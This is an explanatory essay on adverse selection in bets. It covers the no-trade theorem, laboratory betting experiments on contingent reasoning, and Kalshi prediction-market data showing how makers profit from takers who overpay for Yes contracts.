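# "Why is this person offering me this bet?": adverse selection in wagers

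## What an offer to bet tells you, and the no-trade theorem

In a bet, two people agree that one will pay the other depending on how an uncertain question turns out, so one person's gain is the other's loss. Usually one of them proposes the bet after choosing the question, the side and the odds. This exposes the other to adverse selection, the economists' term for the tendency of the deals open to you to be worse than average because better-informed people choose which deals to offer or accept. Your counterparty (the person on the other side) wants this bet, and that is evidence about the question you are betting on. In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey defended the old practice of measuring a person's beliefs by the odds the person would accept, but conceded that "the proposal of a bet may inevitably alter his state of opinion". *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (Morris, 1997)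 uses this remark as an epigraph.

*Bets and updating* (Rischel, 2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple example. A US presidential election is one day away, and you give each of the two candidates a 50% chance. A stranger offers to pay you $20 if the first candidate wins, provided you pay him $10 if the second does. At face value this is generous, since you gain $20 half the time and lose $10 half the time, for an expected profit of $5. The break-even probability, the chance of winning at which the expected profit is zero, is only 1/3.

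Face value ignores how the offer came about. To count the offer as evidence, use Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Your prior odds of winning are 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio is how probable the offer is if you would win the bet, divided by how probable it is if you would lose. Rischel leaves the numbers open, but a small model can supply them. Suppose that a share k of the people who might approach you know the result already, and make the offer only when you would lose. The others know nothing, and make it with probability r whichever candidate is going to win. Then

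likelihood ratio = (1 − k)r / (k + (1 − k)r)

A break-even probability of 1/3 means odds of 1 to 2, so the bet stops being worth taking when this ratio falls to 1/2. That happens at k = r/(1 + r), so the limit on the informed share falls as uninformed people make such offers less often. If they always make them (r = 1), the limit is half of all possible offerers. If they make them one time in ten (r = 0.1), it is about 9%. If 10% of possible offerers are informed, the same $20-against-$10 bet gains you an average of $4.21 when r = 1 and loses you an average of 36 cents when r = 0.1.

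So r measures how ordinary the offer is. It is close to 1 when the offer comes from a friend who bets on everything over dinner, but far from 1 when a stranger crosses the street to give you 2-to-1 on an even election, because hardly anyone without information does that. The stake matters for the same reason. Rischel argues that if someone offers to bet $10,000 rather than $10, you can safely assume they have a fair amount of information. But he also warns against reading too much into small bets, because someone who adopts the other side's probabilities on hearing a five-cent offer is hard to exploit by betting but very easy to fool.

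The most obvious advantage an offerer can have is knowing the answer, but there are others. He may have read the terms more carefully than you. For example, you may think you are betting on who wins the election, while he has noticed that the wording would settle the bet against you if there is a long recount. He may be able to affect the outcome, as when he bets that he will finish a marathon this year. Or he may have picked this question from many. Suppose he has in mind a hundred questions on which you would say 50%, and he knows the answers to five. He knows no more than you do about the other ninety-five, so he offers you bets only on the five.

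Rischel gives an extreme example of this last advantage with an imaginary superintelligence called Omega, which searches all possible bets for the one you would accept that would cost you the most. He pairs it with Omicron, which mainly wants you to believe something false about the election, and so looks for an offer that you will refuse but that will mislead you. You were probably dealing with Omega if you accept the bet, and with Omicron if you revise your beliefs. You therefore end up declining a bet that you think is good, which sounds absurd but is consistent. Whether to take a bet and how far to change your mind are separate decisions, and a clever enough adversary can exploit either.

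However, the rule that determines when a bet is offered can make the offer informative, whatever the person offering it knows or intends. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) gives an example based on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty on Monday and, if a coin has landed tails, again on Tuesday with no memory of the first waking. On one common view, she should give tails a probability of 2/3 whenever she wakes, so a ticket that costs 20 and pays 30 on tails is fair. But if she knows that the bookmaker sells this ticket only on Mondays, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her probability for tails then drops to 1/2, and she should decline.

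### Used cars

The classic account of adverse selection is about used cars. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) noted that owners learn over time whether their car is sound or a "lemon", but buyers can't tell. Sound cars and lemons must therefore sell at the same price. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and keep them, so the cars for sale are worse than the cars on the road. In its paper on the economics prize that Akerlof shared, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called his article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

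His numerical example shows that the process can eliminate all trade. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times that. At any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell. The average quality of the cars for sale is then p/2, so a buyer values the average car at 3p/4, which is less than the price. No car sells at any price, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

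Akerlof found the same pattern in medical insurance for older people, where each rise in premiums drives away the healthier applicants. He quoted a textbook as saying that insurers tend to "give a second look" to people who apply without being approached by an agent. An insurer with an unexpected applicant is in much the same position as you are with the stranger and his $20.

### The no-trade theorem

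Trade in Akerlof's market would create a surplus, but ignorance prevents it. A bet for money creates no surplus to begin with. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) asked what happens when private information is the only reason to trade. Their example is a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and wonders whether to speculate on it.

The no-trade theorem applies to traders who have already made every trade that could benefit some of them without harming others. None of them likes risk for its own sake, and they agree on how to read evidence. Each then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that a further trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, then everyone is indifferent between making it and doing nothing. If they all strictly dislike risk, there is no such trade. The economist Milton Harris named this the Groucho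 Marx theorem, after the comedian's line "I'd never join any club that would have me for a member." *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) gives a plainer version, in which Aaronson tries to sell you a share for $50. You should reason that he wouldn't offer it unless he knew something that made it worth less, and then you don't want it either.

The no-trade theorem relies heavily on common knowledge. Geanakoplos (1992), in *Common Knowledge*, defines it as a fact that each person knows, that each knows the others know, that each knows that each knows, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives a way to find it in practice, which is to list the possible states of the world and link any two that somebody cannot tell apart. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state that can be reached from the true one by any chain of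 links.

The proof is short if you and your counterparty start with the same beliefs, bet money, and care only about the average result. Because acceptance is common knowledge, you both accept in every state reachable from the true one. Whatever information you might have received in those states, you expect to gain or break even, so your average result over all of them is at least zero. The same is true for your counterparty. But in each state your gain is his loss, and you both average over the same states with the same probabilities, so both averages must be zero.

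Milgrom and Stokey's general proof is similar. If everyone were willing to trade in those states and somebody strictly gained, the group could have agreed beforehand to make that trade only in those states. That agreement would have benefited somebody without making anyone worse off, and the proof assumes that no such agreement was still available.

### How refusal spreads

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the theorem with two bettors, here called Ann and Ben, and a one-dollar bet at even odds. The table gives the probability of each of the five possible states together with each result, and what each bettor learns.

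| State | Ann wins | Ben wins | Ann learns | Ben learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the true state is 3. Ann learns that it is 3 or 4. Those two rows have a total probability of 0.30, and she wins with 0.20 of it, so her chance of winning is 2/3. Ben learns that it is 2 or 3, and the same calculation gives him a 2/3 chance as well. Both calculations are correct. If Ann and Ben are naive, they both accept, each expecting to profit from an even-money bet.

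A slightly more careful Ann asks what she could learn from Ben's acceptance. In state 3 he would put his chance at 2/3 and accept. In state 4 he would know only that the state was 4 or 5, put his chance at 5/9, and accept as well. Since he would accept either way, she concludes that she learns nothing from his acceptance, and she bets. Ben reasons likewise. Milgrom and Stokey call this first-order sophistication. Ann has asked the right question, but she has assumed that Ben ignores what he could learn from her acceptance.

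If Ann and Ben are both fully rational, the reasoning starts at the ends of the table. In state 1 Ben knows the state exactly, sees that his chance is only 1/5, and refuses. If Ann has learned "1 or 2", her chance is 5/9 before she takes Ben's decision into account. The bet takes effect only if Ben accepts, and he never accepts in state 1, so she can only get a bet in state 2, where her chance is 1/4. She therefore refuses. Similarly, Ann refuses in state 5, so if Ben has learned "4 or 5", he can only get a bet in state 4, where his chance is also 1/4, and he refuses too.

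This affects Ann in the original story, who has learned "3 or 4". Her 2/3 chance of winning depended on state 4, where she wins three times in four, but Ben will no longer bet in that state. That leaves only state 3, where the bet is a coin flip. Ben has lost his advantage too, because Ann will no longer bet in state 2. They may still bet in state 3, but neither expects to gain, and any dislike of risk makes both refuse.

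Economists call this contingent reasoning. Before deciding whether to agree, you work out what would have to be true for the other side to agree. This is laborious even with five states, and laboratory subjects often fail at it. In everyday bets, the first step may be the most useful. You rule out the circumstances in which your counterparty would certainly have refused, then check whether you still like the bet.

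### Which assumptions fail

People do bet, and traders do profit from private information. In *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument*, on his blog Uneasy Money, the economist David Glasner argues that the no-trade theorem would have been profound as a *reductio ad absurdum* of rational expectations, the assumption that traders draw every available inference from prices and offers. The theorem implies that private information is never valuable, which is plainly false. Milgrom and Stokey acknowledged the problem, asking why anyone would gather information that brings no profit. The objection seems right if the theorem is meant to describe markets. But the theorem is still useful to someone weighing a single offer, because if both sides are keen to bet, at least one of its conditions has failed, and it matters a good deal which one.

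The no-trade theorem may not apply because earlier trade has left some gains unrealized. A farmer who sells his crop forward gives up some expected profit for a certain income, and the buyer can gladly accept even if neither knows more than the other. The theorem may also not apply because plenty of people enjoy gambling. You would like to bet against someone who is betting for fun, and markets depend on such uninformed traders.

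The parties may also disagree about what evidence means. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) gives an example in which two traders each start with 5 units of a good in all three possible states. They interpret the same public information differently, and both then prefer a deal in which one gives up 0.19 units in the first and third states in return for 0.30 in the second. Neither began with any risk to insure against, so the deal is pure speculation.

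Whether it is common knowledge that both sides accept depends on how they trade. Neeman (1996), in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, points out that a handshake creates this common knowledge. Two traders who send separate orders to a middleman lack it, since neither knows when ordering whether the other has ordered too. Neeman proves that even then, if both traders are certain to act rationally, neither can strictly prefer the trade. A small doubt about the other side's rationality is enough to make betting possible again. He describes a trader who reaches his desk at nine every morning but might one day be late, leaving a junior to buy what he would have sold. Nobody actually has to be late. If traders suspect that others may suspect it, they can be almost sure of each other's rationality and still make bets of any size, provided they are not too averse to risk. Neeman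 presents this as a formal version of the idea that people trade because they think they are smarter than others.

Different starting beliefs are the most defensible reason to bet. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem allows traders to start with different opinions about the outcome, but it assumes they have already made whatever bets those differences justified. Two strangers who start with different beliefs and have never traded have made no such bets, so they may rationally make one now.

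*No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) observes that if everyone knows one party always knows the answer, nobody else should take either side, whatever they believed to start with. Galanis shows that a much weaker condition also prevents trade. It is enough that one party would know, in some state the group cannot jointly rule out, that the value at stake is above a certain threshold, and in another such state that it is below. His example is an oil expert who has run tests on a well. Her estimate must differ between the two states whatever her prior beliefs, so it cannot be common knowledge, and a trade based on openly known estimates cannot start. Two people who each hold half the answer can still trade. Galanis constructs a case in which they knowingly disagree and trade, even though pooling their information would settle the question. His result covers people whose estimates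 are openly known, and a stranger who merely accepts a bet has revealed less than that.

### Refusing both sides

Morris works out how different two people's beliefs have to be before they will bet with each other on whether a Republican will win a presidential election. Each person privately receives a signal s between 0 and 1. Its probability density is 2s if the Republican is going to win and 2(1 − s) if not, so high signals are more common when the Republican is going to win. Both people know each other's prior beliefs, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept.

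If they start with the same prior, they never bet, as the no-trade theorem would suggest. A modest disagreement is not enough in this example either, because the prior odds of the person backing the Republican must be more than four times the other person's. Priors of 60% and 40% give odds of 1.5 and 0.67, a ratio of only 2.25, so two people with those priors would not bet at any price.

At 75% and 25% the ratio is nine, and they can trade. Suppose the more confident person receives a signal of exactly 1/2, which tells him nothing, so he still puts the Republican's chance of winning at 75%. Based on that belief alone, he would pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Republican wins. By Morris's formula he should pay at most 50 cents, because a counterparty willing to sell to him has probably seen bad news. He won't sell such a ticket at any price either, because a less confident person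 would want to buy it only after seeing very good news. So above 50 cents he refuses both sides of the bet, even though he has a firm opinion on the question. Morris shows that when signals vary smoothly, there is generally a range of prices at which a person won't trade, and that range includes the person's own estimate.

With coarser signals, a better price can make a bet worse. In another of his examples, one person starts with a probability of 5/6 and the other with 1/2, and each sees a good or bad signal that is right two times in three. The first person, having seen a bad signal, will buy a $1 ticket at 70 cents but not at 60. At 70 cents, his counterparty sells whatever signal she has seen. At 60 cents, she sells only if her signal was also bad, and two bad signals lower his estimate to 5/9, which makes the ticket worth about 56 cents to him.

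Morris suspects that people carry this caution into settings where it does not belong. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are backing. If someone offered you only a bet on red from the second urn, you would have good reason to suspect that it held few red balls. But in the experiment you choose the colour, so whoever filled the urn cannot steer you towards the losing one. Morris suggests that people are still applying a rule that is sensible elsewhere, that someone who asks for your odds is probably about to exploit you. With a real offer, it therefore helps to ask whether you may take the other side at the same price. A counterparty who agrees can profit from what he knows only if he has correctly guessed which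 side you will choose.

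## Do people ask the question? Laboratory betting games

In a laboratory game the experimenter decides who knows what, so it is possible to calculate how much your counterparty's consent should tell you. Magnani and Oprea (2026), in *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*, tested whether people make the right inference, using a game about as simple as the no-trade theorem allows. One player holds a red object and the other a blue one. One colour, equally likely to be red or blue, is worth $10, and the other is worth $2. Each player gets a private clue about which colour is worth more, and each clue is right 70% of the time. Both then say whether they want to swap. If both agree, they exchange objects and each pays the experimenter a $2 fee.

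Suppose you hold red and your clue points to blue. Based on the clue alone, swapping gives you a 70% chance of gaining $8 and a 30% chance of losing $8, for an average gain of $3.20, or $1.20 after the fee. But a counterparty who holds blue has reason to swap only if his clue points to red. The two clues are equally reliable, so they cancel out. If the swap goes through, you are as likely to lose $8 as to gain it, and you lose the $2 fee on average, so you do better to refuse. Of the 250 people whom Magnani and Oprea recruited online, 66% agreed to swap. A taste for risk can't explain this, because the object players receive is as risky as the one they give up.

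### Why people agree to swap

Players might choose carelessly, trust their own clue too much, or fail to consider what the other side's willingness to swap implies. To separate these mistakes, Magnani and Oprea had the same people make several decisions. In three of them, a player's own clue showed that she already held the valuable object, so only carelessness could lead her to swap. Each time, between 10% and 20% of players swapped anyway. A third did so at least once, but only five people did so all three times.

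In other decisions, players saw both clues. When the clues disagree, each colour is equally likely to be valuable, so a swap just costs the fee, whichever player received which clue. Yet players gave their own information extra weight, with 32% swapping when their own clue favoured it and 18% when only their counterparty's did.

The largest gap is between that 32% and the 66% in the original game. A player whose clue favours swapping is in much the same position in both games, because a sensible counterparty agrees only when his clue points the opposite way. She has to work this out herself in the original game. Showing it on the screen, as the other game does, halved the share who swapped. Magnani and Oprea estimate that at least a third of players, and perhaps as many as 54%, skipped the contingent reasoning.

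Economists model this mistake with cursed equilibrium, in which players correctly predict how often others will accept but neglect how acceptance depends on what the others know. In the swap game, a fully cursed player thinks her chance of gaining is 70%, when it is actually 50%. A partly cursed player gives some weight to each figure, and swapping starts to look worthwhile to her once the wrong one gets 62.5% of the weight. Magnani and Oprea estimate that players give it 100%, though with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

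These players do not seem to have ignored the implications of consent because they thought their counterparties were swapping at random. Players who expected their counterparties to do well on an intelligence test ignored those implications just as often as everyone else. If a counterparty does swap at random, you learn nothing from his consent and may as well follow your own clue. Real counterparties were not random enough to justify this. Given how people played, agreeing to swap on an unfavourable clue lost about 30 cents on average.

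Intelligence did not help either. Players who scored at or above the median on the same test were slightly more likely than the rest to swap in the original game, and so were players who answered every question about the rules correctly. Magnani and Oprea suggest that people may be saving effort rather than reaching the limits of their ability.

Overconfidence is the popular explanation for excessive trading. Magnani and Oprea tested it by making the accuracy of each player's clue depend on her own test score, from 50% for no correct answers to 92% for six. The share of players who followed their own clue when the two clues disagreed rose from 32% to 50%. More players expected to outscore their counterparty (40%) than to be outscored (22%), but those who rated themselves higher were no more inclined to overweight their own clue. Magnani and Oprea conclude that a clue linked to your own skill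 attracts more of your attention. An earlier version of their experiment had pointed to overconfidence, but they had not asked those players what they believed. The new result counts somewhat against the idea, which Neeman formalised, that people trade because they think they are smarter than others.

### Knowing when to be suspicious

Suspicion is the right response to a bet for money, but some offers come from people who gain only if you do. Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021), in *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory*, studied whether people can tell these two kinds of offer apart. Two players, Alice and Bob, vote between a safe option and a risky one, and they get the risky one only if both vote for it. The safe option pays each of them $12 in some rounds and $16 in others. The risky option pays $10 or $20, depending on a coin toss. Both receive the same amount if their interests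 are aligned, but one receives $20 and the other $10 if their interests are opposed. Alice sees how the coin landed. Bob knows only whether their interests are aligned or opposed, and that Alice has seen the coin.

Bob's vote matters only if Alice has voted for the risky option, which she should do only when it pays her $20. In that case, the risky option pays Bob $20 if their interests are aligned and $10 if they are opposed. So he should vote for the risky option in every aligned round and the safe option in every opposed round, whatever the safe option pays. The table shows the share of Bobs who voted for the risky option.

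| Safe option pays | Interests | Bob should choose | Alice informed | Neither informed | Informed robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | Opposed | Safe | 48% | 78% | 23% |
| $12 | Aligned | Risky | 86% | 88% | 82% |
| $16 | Opposed | Safe | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| $16 | Aligned | Risky | 33% | 8% | 46% |

The risky option pays $15 on average, so at face value it beats $12 and loses to $16. Face value happens to give the right answer in the second and third rows, so only the opposed round at $12 and the aligned round at $16 test whether Bob considers what Alice knows. To measure how much her information affected his choice, Ali and colleagues also ran the game with neither player informed. Some people might avoid the opposed rounds merely because they dislike unequal payments, but they would do that whether or not Alice had seen the coin. Her knowledge cut the share choosing the risky option from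 78% to 48% in the opposed round at $12, and raised it from 8% to 33% in the aligned round at $16. People do respond to what the other side knows, but about half still took the risky option when it was a bad deal, and two-thirds refused it when it was a good one.

The Bobs were better at recognizing when to distrust the Alices than when to trust them. 52% chose correctly in both opposed rounds, while 30% did so in all the aligned rounds. But misplaced distrust cost more than misplaced trust. Given how the Alices actually voted, a Bob who voted for the risky option in the opposed round at $12 could expect $11.60, 40 cents less than the safe payment. A Bob who chose the safe $16 in the aligned round gave up an expected $17.90, a loss of $1.90.

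Some Bobs may have doubted that Alice would vote in her own interest. That doubt would have been reasonable, because 9% of informed players in the opposed rounds at $12 voted for the risky option when it would cost them money. To remove it, Ali and colleagues replaced Alice with a robot for a new group and told players that the robot would always vote for whatever paid it more. The share who got every round right rose from 21% to 40%. The players then answered questions about what the robot's vote revealed, and 89% answered all of them correctly. When they played again, 57% got every round right. Of those who still made mistakes, 77% had answered every question correctly. These players could do each step of the contingent reasoning when asked, but did not combine the steps when choosing.

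### Why distrust lasts

Ali and colleagues suspected that people learn suspicion better than trust from everyday experience. If Bob wrongly votes for the risky option when interests are opposed, he receives $10 and can see that he would have done better with the safe $12. If he wrongly votes for the safe option when interests are aligned, he receives $16 and never finds out that Alice had seen a $20 payment for both of them, so he can keep a false belief about her indefinitely.

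They tested this by giving two more groups 20 practice rounds against the robot. After each round, one group learned only their own payoff, while the other also learned how the coin had landed and how the robot had voted, so they could see what they had missed. In the opposed rounds afterwards, the extra feedback made little difference, with 78% and 82% choosing correctly throughout. In the aligned rounds, it raised the share from 63% to 76%. Ali and colleagues predicted this pattern, although the evidence for the improvement is moderate (p = 0.065, with about 85 people in each group).

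If you turn down every bet, you have the same problem. You avoid the informed traders, but you don't learn how many of the offers came from people who knew no more than you did. But bets on public questions are easier to learn from than Bob's votes, because you can usually find out the result whether or not you bet. If you write down the offers you decline, you can check later how they would have turned out.

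### What players look at before betting

Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014), in *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?*, recorded what people look at before they decide. Their betting games have three equally likely states, A, B and C. One player learns whether the state is C, and the other learns whether it is A. Each can bet or take a sure payment, and the bet takes effect only if both choose it. The payoffs are hidden in boxes on a screen, and a player can see one only while holding down the mouse button on its box.

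Suppose you know that the state is A or B, and the sure payment is 10. Your average payoff from betting looks good only because you would do well in A. But if the state is A, your counterparty knows it and will refuse, because betting would pay him nothing. You can therefore get the bet only in B, where it pays you less than 10. To work this out, you have to open the box that shows his payoff in A.

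Some situations require another step of reasoning. When the state is B or C, your counterparty in this example knows that it isn't A. But to predict whether you will bet, he has to consider what you would expect him to do in A. That depends on his own payoff in A, so he needs to look at that payoff even though he knows he cannot receive it.

Brocas and colleagues compared players' choices with the equilibrium choice, meaning the one that is best if everyone reasons fully. In cases where averaging your own payoffs would give a different answer, students at Caltech made the equilibrium choice 63% of the time when it took one step of reasoning about the other player, and students at UCLA 48%. When it took two steps, the rates were 27% and 22%. Players who opened all the necessary boxes were two to five times as likely to make the equilibrium choice as those who did not. Even so, in the two-step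 situations, about two-thirds of the players who had opened those boxes did not make the equilibrium choice.

Only seven of the 58 players consistently looked where they needed to and usually made the equilibrium choice. These seven spent more time on their counterparty's payoffs than on their own. The largest group, 21 players, decided quickly, looked mostly at their own payoffs and rarely made the equilibrium choice.

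The seven strategic players did not earn the most. Brocas and colleagues scored earnings on a scale where 0 is what random choices would earn and 1 is the most a player could earn against the actual opponents. In one-step situations, the strategic group scored 0.79 and the quick deciders −0.34. In two-step situations, the strategic group scored about 0 and the quick deciders 0.59. The equilibrium choice in a two-step situation is best only if the opponent makes the equilibrium choice in his own one-step situation, and opponents did not do so nearly half the time. The strategic players therefore turned down some bets that were worth taking against these opponents.

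A group of 12 who did moderately well in both situations earned the most overall. They looked at everything relevant but often departed from equilibrium in the two-step cases. Brocas and colleagues think this was probably luck rather than a shrewd reading of their opponents, since the group did not improve with experience. Even so, the results support taking the first step of contingent reasoning, which is to rule out the cases in which your counterparty would obviously refuse. They also support being wary of the later steps, because assuming that he had done the same to you did not pay off.

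### Learning from losses

If misplaced trust corrects itself, people who bet repeatedly should learn to stop. The evidence that they do is mixed. In *No trade*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2011) studied a seller and a buyer who each privately know part of what determines an asset's value. In theory they should never trade, but they traded between 19% and 35% of the time, depending on how the value was calculated and how the pair set the price.

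The working-paper version of *No Trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2007) reports who lost. Each player saw a number from 0 to 100, and in one version of the game the asset was worth the average of the two numbers. Sellers asked for 61.5 on average and would have gained 13.9 points a round if every buyer had accepted. But buyers tended to accept when their own number was high, and sellers lost an average of 4.6 points on the sales that went through. Players showed little sign of learning, even though they took both roles over 20 rounds and saw the other side's number after each one. Buyers also paid more when the seller named a price first than they were willing to bid without seeing one, so seeing a definite offer seems to have made them less careful.

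Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2011), in *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, found more learning. They compared zero-sum markets, where one trader's gain was the other's loss, with markets where both could gain. People did not work out for themselves that they should stop trading in the zero-sum markets, but they came closer to stopping as they gained experience. The 2008 working-paper version reports that trade started at similar levels in both kinds of market. Over 30 rounds, it fell substantially in the zero-sum markets and held steady in the others, where each trade earned both parties a commission. Traders who had lost money became more cautious, asking more to sell and offering less to buy.

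Other games produced much slower learning. *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting* (Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues, 2015) studies bets in which the players lose money as a group. Under some conditions, people still bet more often after 250 rounds with immediate feedback than if they had chosen at random. A model in which people repeat whatever worked in a few similar past cases can reproduce this result.

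One likely reason for the difference is how clearly a loss reveals the mistake. When Bob trusts a self-interested robot whose interests oppose his, he loses every time the risky option goes through. An ordinary bad bet wins fairly often, and a few remembered wins can keep someone betting. Angrisani and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since trade came closest to disappearing where the clues most reliably indicated the asset's value.

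### What these games can and cannot show

In many of these games refusal is always correct, so every careless choice counts as excessive trading. Players may also trade because they are bored or because they assume nobody would recruit them to do nothing. Angrisani and colleagues allowed for this by measuring how much people still traded when one or both clues were public. Brocas and colleagues used games in which betting was sometimes right, and found that people made about as many mistakes in those as in games where they should have refused. In the swap game, the 10–20% who swapped against their own clue give a rough measure of careless trading, far below 66%.

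The stakes in these experiments were small, so the results don't show how people would treat a $10,000 offer. Magnani and Oprea paid a bonus to only one participant in five, and a swap decision could earn at most $10. Brocas and colleagues multiplied the payments by five for one group of 20 students, who earned about $100 each, and saw no improvement. But Angrisani and colleagues describe an experiment by Søvik in which people bet much less than in an earlier study by Sonsino and colleagues. Søvik had raised the stakes, but she had also changed other features.

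The tasks also leave out much of what makes a real offer suspicious. The experimenter assigns the objects, clues and counterparties, and usually fixes the terms, so nobody has searched for a question you are likely to get wrong. People might be more suspicious of a stranger offering generous odds than of a red object on a screen, and so do better outside the laboratory. But the instructions tell players that their counterparty has private information, which a stranger offering a bet has no reason to mention.

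## Who wins when strangers bet: records from prediction markets

Unlike laboratory subjects, strangers on a prediction market choose which questions to bet on, at what price and for how much. The two largest markets are Kalshi, a federally licensed US exchange, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. Both offer contracts on yes/no questions. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a No contract does the reverse. A contract's price is therefore its break-even probability, so a contract that costs 32 cents must have a 32% chance of paying out for the buyer to break even on average.

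Traders on a prediction market like Kalshi bet with each other, not with the exchange. One trader, the maker, posts an offer, and another, the taker, accepts it. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a Kalshi market on whether US prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. A taker could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72 cents. The two sides of a contract together put up the $1 that the winner collects, so the 72-cent price for No came from a maker who offered 28 cents for Yes. The spread was 4 cents, the difference between buying Yes at 32 and selling it at 28. Anyone who disliked both prices could post an offer in between and wait for someone to accept it.

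This reverses the position in the stranger's election bet. The maker offers a price to everyone and the takers pick the offers they like, so the maker has to wonder why someone has accepted.

### What a maker has to charge

The standard model of this problem comes from a 1985 paper by the economists Glosten and Milgrom. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening. A share m of traders know the outcome, and they buy Yes if the event will happen and sell Yes if it won't. The rest buy or sell at random. Then

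chance that a trader buys Yes, if the event will happen = m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2

chance that a trader buys Yes, if it won't = (1 − m)/2

The two outcomes were equally likely at first, and a fraction m of traders know which one will occur, so the probability of the event after someone buys Yes is (1 + m)/2. A maker who sells Yes for less than that loses money on average. By the same reasoning, a maker who buys Yes breaks even at (1 − m)/2. If one trader in ten knows the outcome, these prices are 55 and 45 cents.

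To check this, imagine 200 traders, of whom 20 know the outcome. Of the other 180, 90 buy Yes regardless of the outcome. If the event happens, the maker sells 110 contracts at 55 cents and loses 45 cents on each, or $49.50. If it doesn't, the maker sells only 90 and keeps 55 cents on each, which is also $49.50. The uninformed traders pay for the maker's losses to the informed ones. The maker's likelihood ratio is (1 − m)/(1 + m), which is the formula for the stranger's election bet with k = m and r = 1/2. As m approaches 1, the spread widens until no uninformed traders are left to pay for it and trade stops, much as in the no-trade theorem.

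The spreads on Kalshi are too narrow to cover market makers' losses to informed traders. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found that takers pay about 3 cents more than the midpoint between the bid and ask prices. For a contract at 50 cents, that covers a maker's losses only if at most 6% of takers are informed. If 20% were, the maker would have to charge 10 cents. A market maker in shares can usually close the position soon after trading with an informed buyer, and loses a few cents. A maker who sells Yes at 57 cents to a buyer who knows the event will happen, and holds the position to the end, loses 43 cents. Makers have stayed in the markets where informed traders are most common, although this reasoning implies they should leave.

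### The Bezos market

In February 2026, Kalshi had a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. Yes opened at 62 cents and briefly reached 95. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Bezos's stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a university fraternity event, and members bet on what they had heard. The day after the market opened, a surge of takers bought No, and the price of Yes fell to around 40 cents. The market settled at No.

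Makers lost money to the early No buyers, but Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that the makers ended up $29,274 ahead, or 3.3 cents a contract. Takers bought 370,000 No contracts and 518,000 Yes contracts, and paid an average of only 19 cents for Yes, so most of the Yes buyers must have arrived after the price had dropped. They may have thought they were getting a bargain, but the low price was a sign that other traders knew more than they did.

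In a similar market on whether the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend the game, the price of Yes stayed near 77 cents until game day. He did not attend, and makers earned $1.18 million. Bartlett and O'Hara note that a quick search would have shown he went in 2017, 2019 and 2022. Buyers may have mistaken this easily found record for an advantage.

Makers lost $85,407 in 40 minutes in a Kalshi market on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call in January 2026. About three minutes into the call, an executive said "Warner Brothers" and the price of Yes jumped, but Kalshi's rules required the exact phrase. Takers then bought 210,000 No contracts and only 71,000 Yes contracts, and the price of Yes fell from about 90 cents to below 40. The No buyers needed no inside information, because anyone could listen to the call and read the rules.

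### Why makers earn more where informed trading is worse

Bartlett and O'Hara analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi between July 2021 and March 2026 to find out which of these cases is typical. They compared "single-name" markets, about one person or company, with broad markets such as those on inflation, share indices and the price of Bitcoin. A few insiders may know that a chief executive is about to leave, but nobody knows where the S&P 500 will close tomorrow, so you would expect one-sided buying to move prices further in single-name markets. It did, and very little of the movement reversed afterwards.

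Yet makers netted 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets, more than twice the 0.82 cents they netted in broad markets. In single-name markets they won 63.4% of contracts, gaining an average of 16.34 cents on each win and losing 23.13 cents on each loss. These figures ignore fees and assume that makers hold every contract until it settles. Holding to settlement seems a reasonable assumption, since Bartlett and O'Hara found that makers on Polymarket held 92% of their positions in single-event markets to the end. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in one day of trading on Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, where the most persistent makers earned 91.4% of their profit at settlement.

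Makers do so well because takers overpay for Yes. In single-name markets, 61% of the contracts takers bought were Yes, but only 32.5% of contracts were in markets that settled at Yes. Yes contracts priced at 40 to 49 cents won 37% of the time. On average, Yes cost 4.5 cents too much in single-name markets and 0.2 cents too much in broad ones. The table shows makers' total profits and losses in single-name markets.

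| | Market settled at No | Market settled at Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Taker bought Yes | +$18.22 million | −$8.31 million |
| Taker bought No | −$11.97 million | +$6.65 million |

Some of the takers who were right knew the outcome and others were lucky, so informed takers won at most $20.28 million, the total in the two negative cells. The takers who were wrong lost $24.87 million. Most people drawn to a question about a famous person have an opinion about the answer, and only a few know it.

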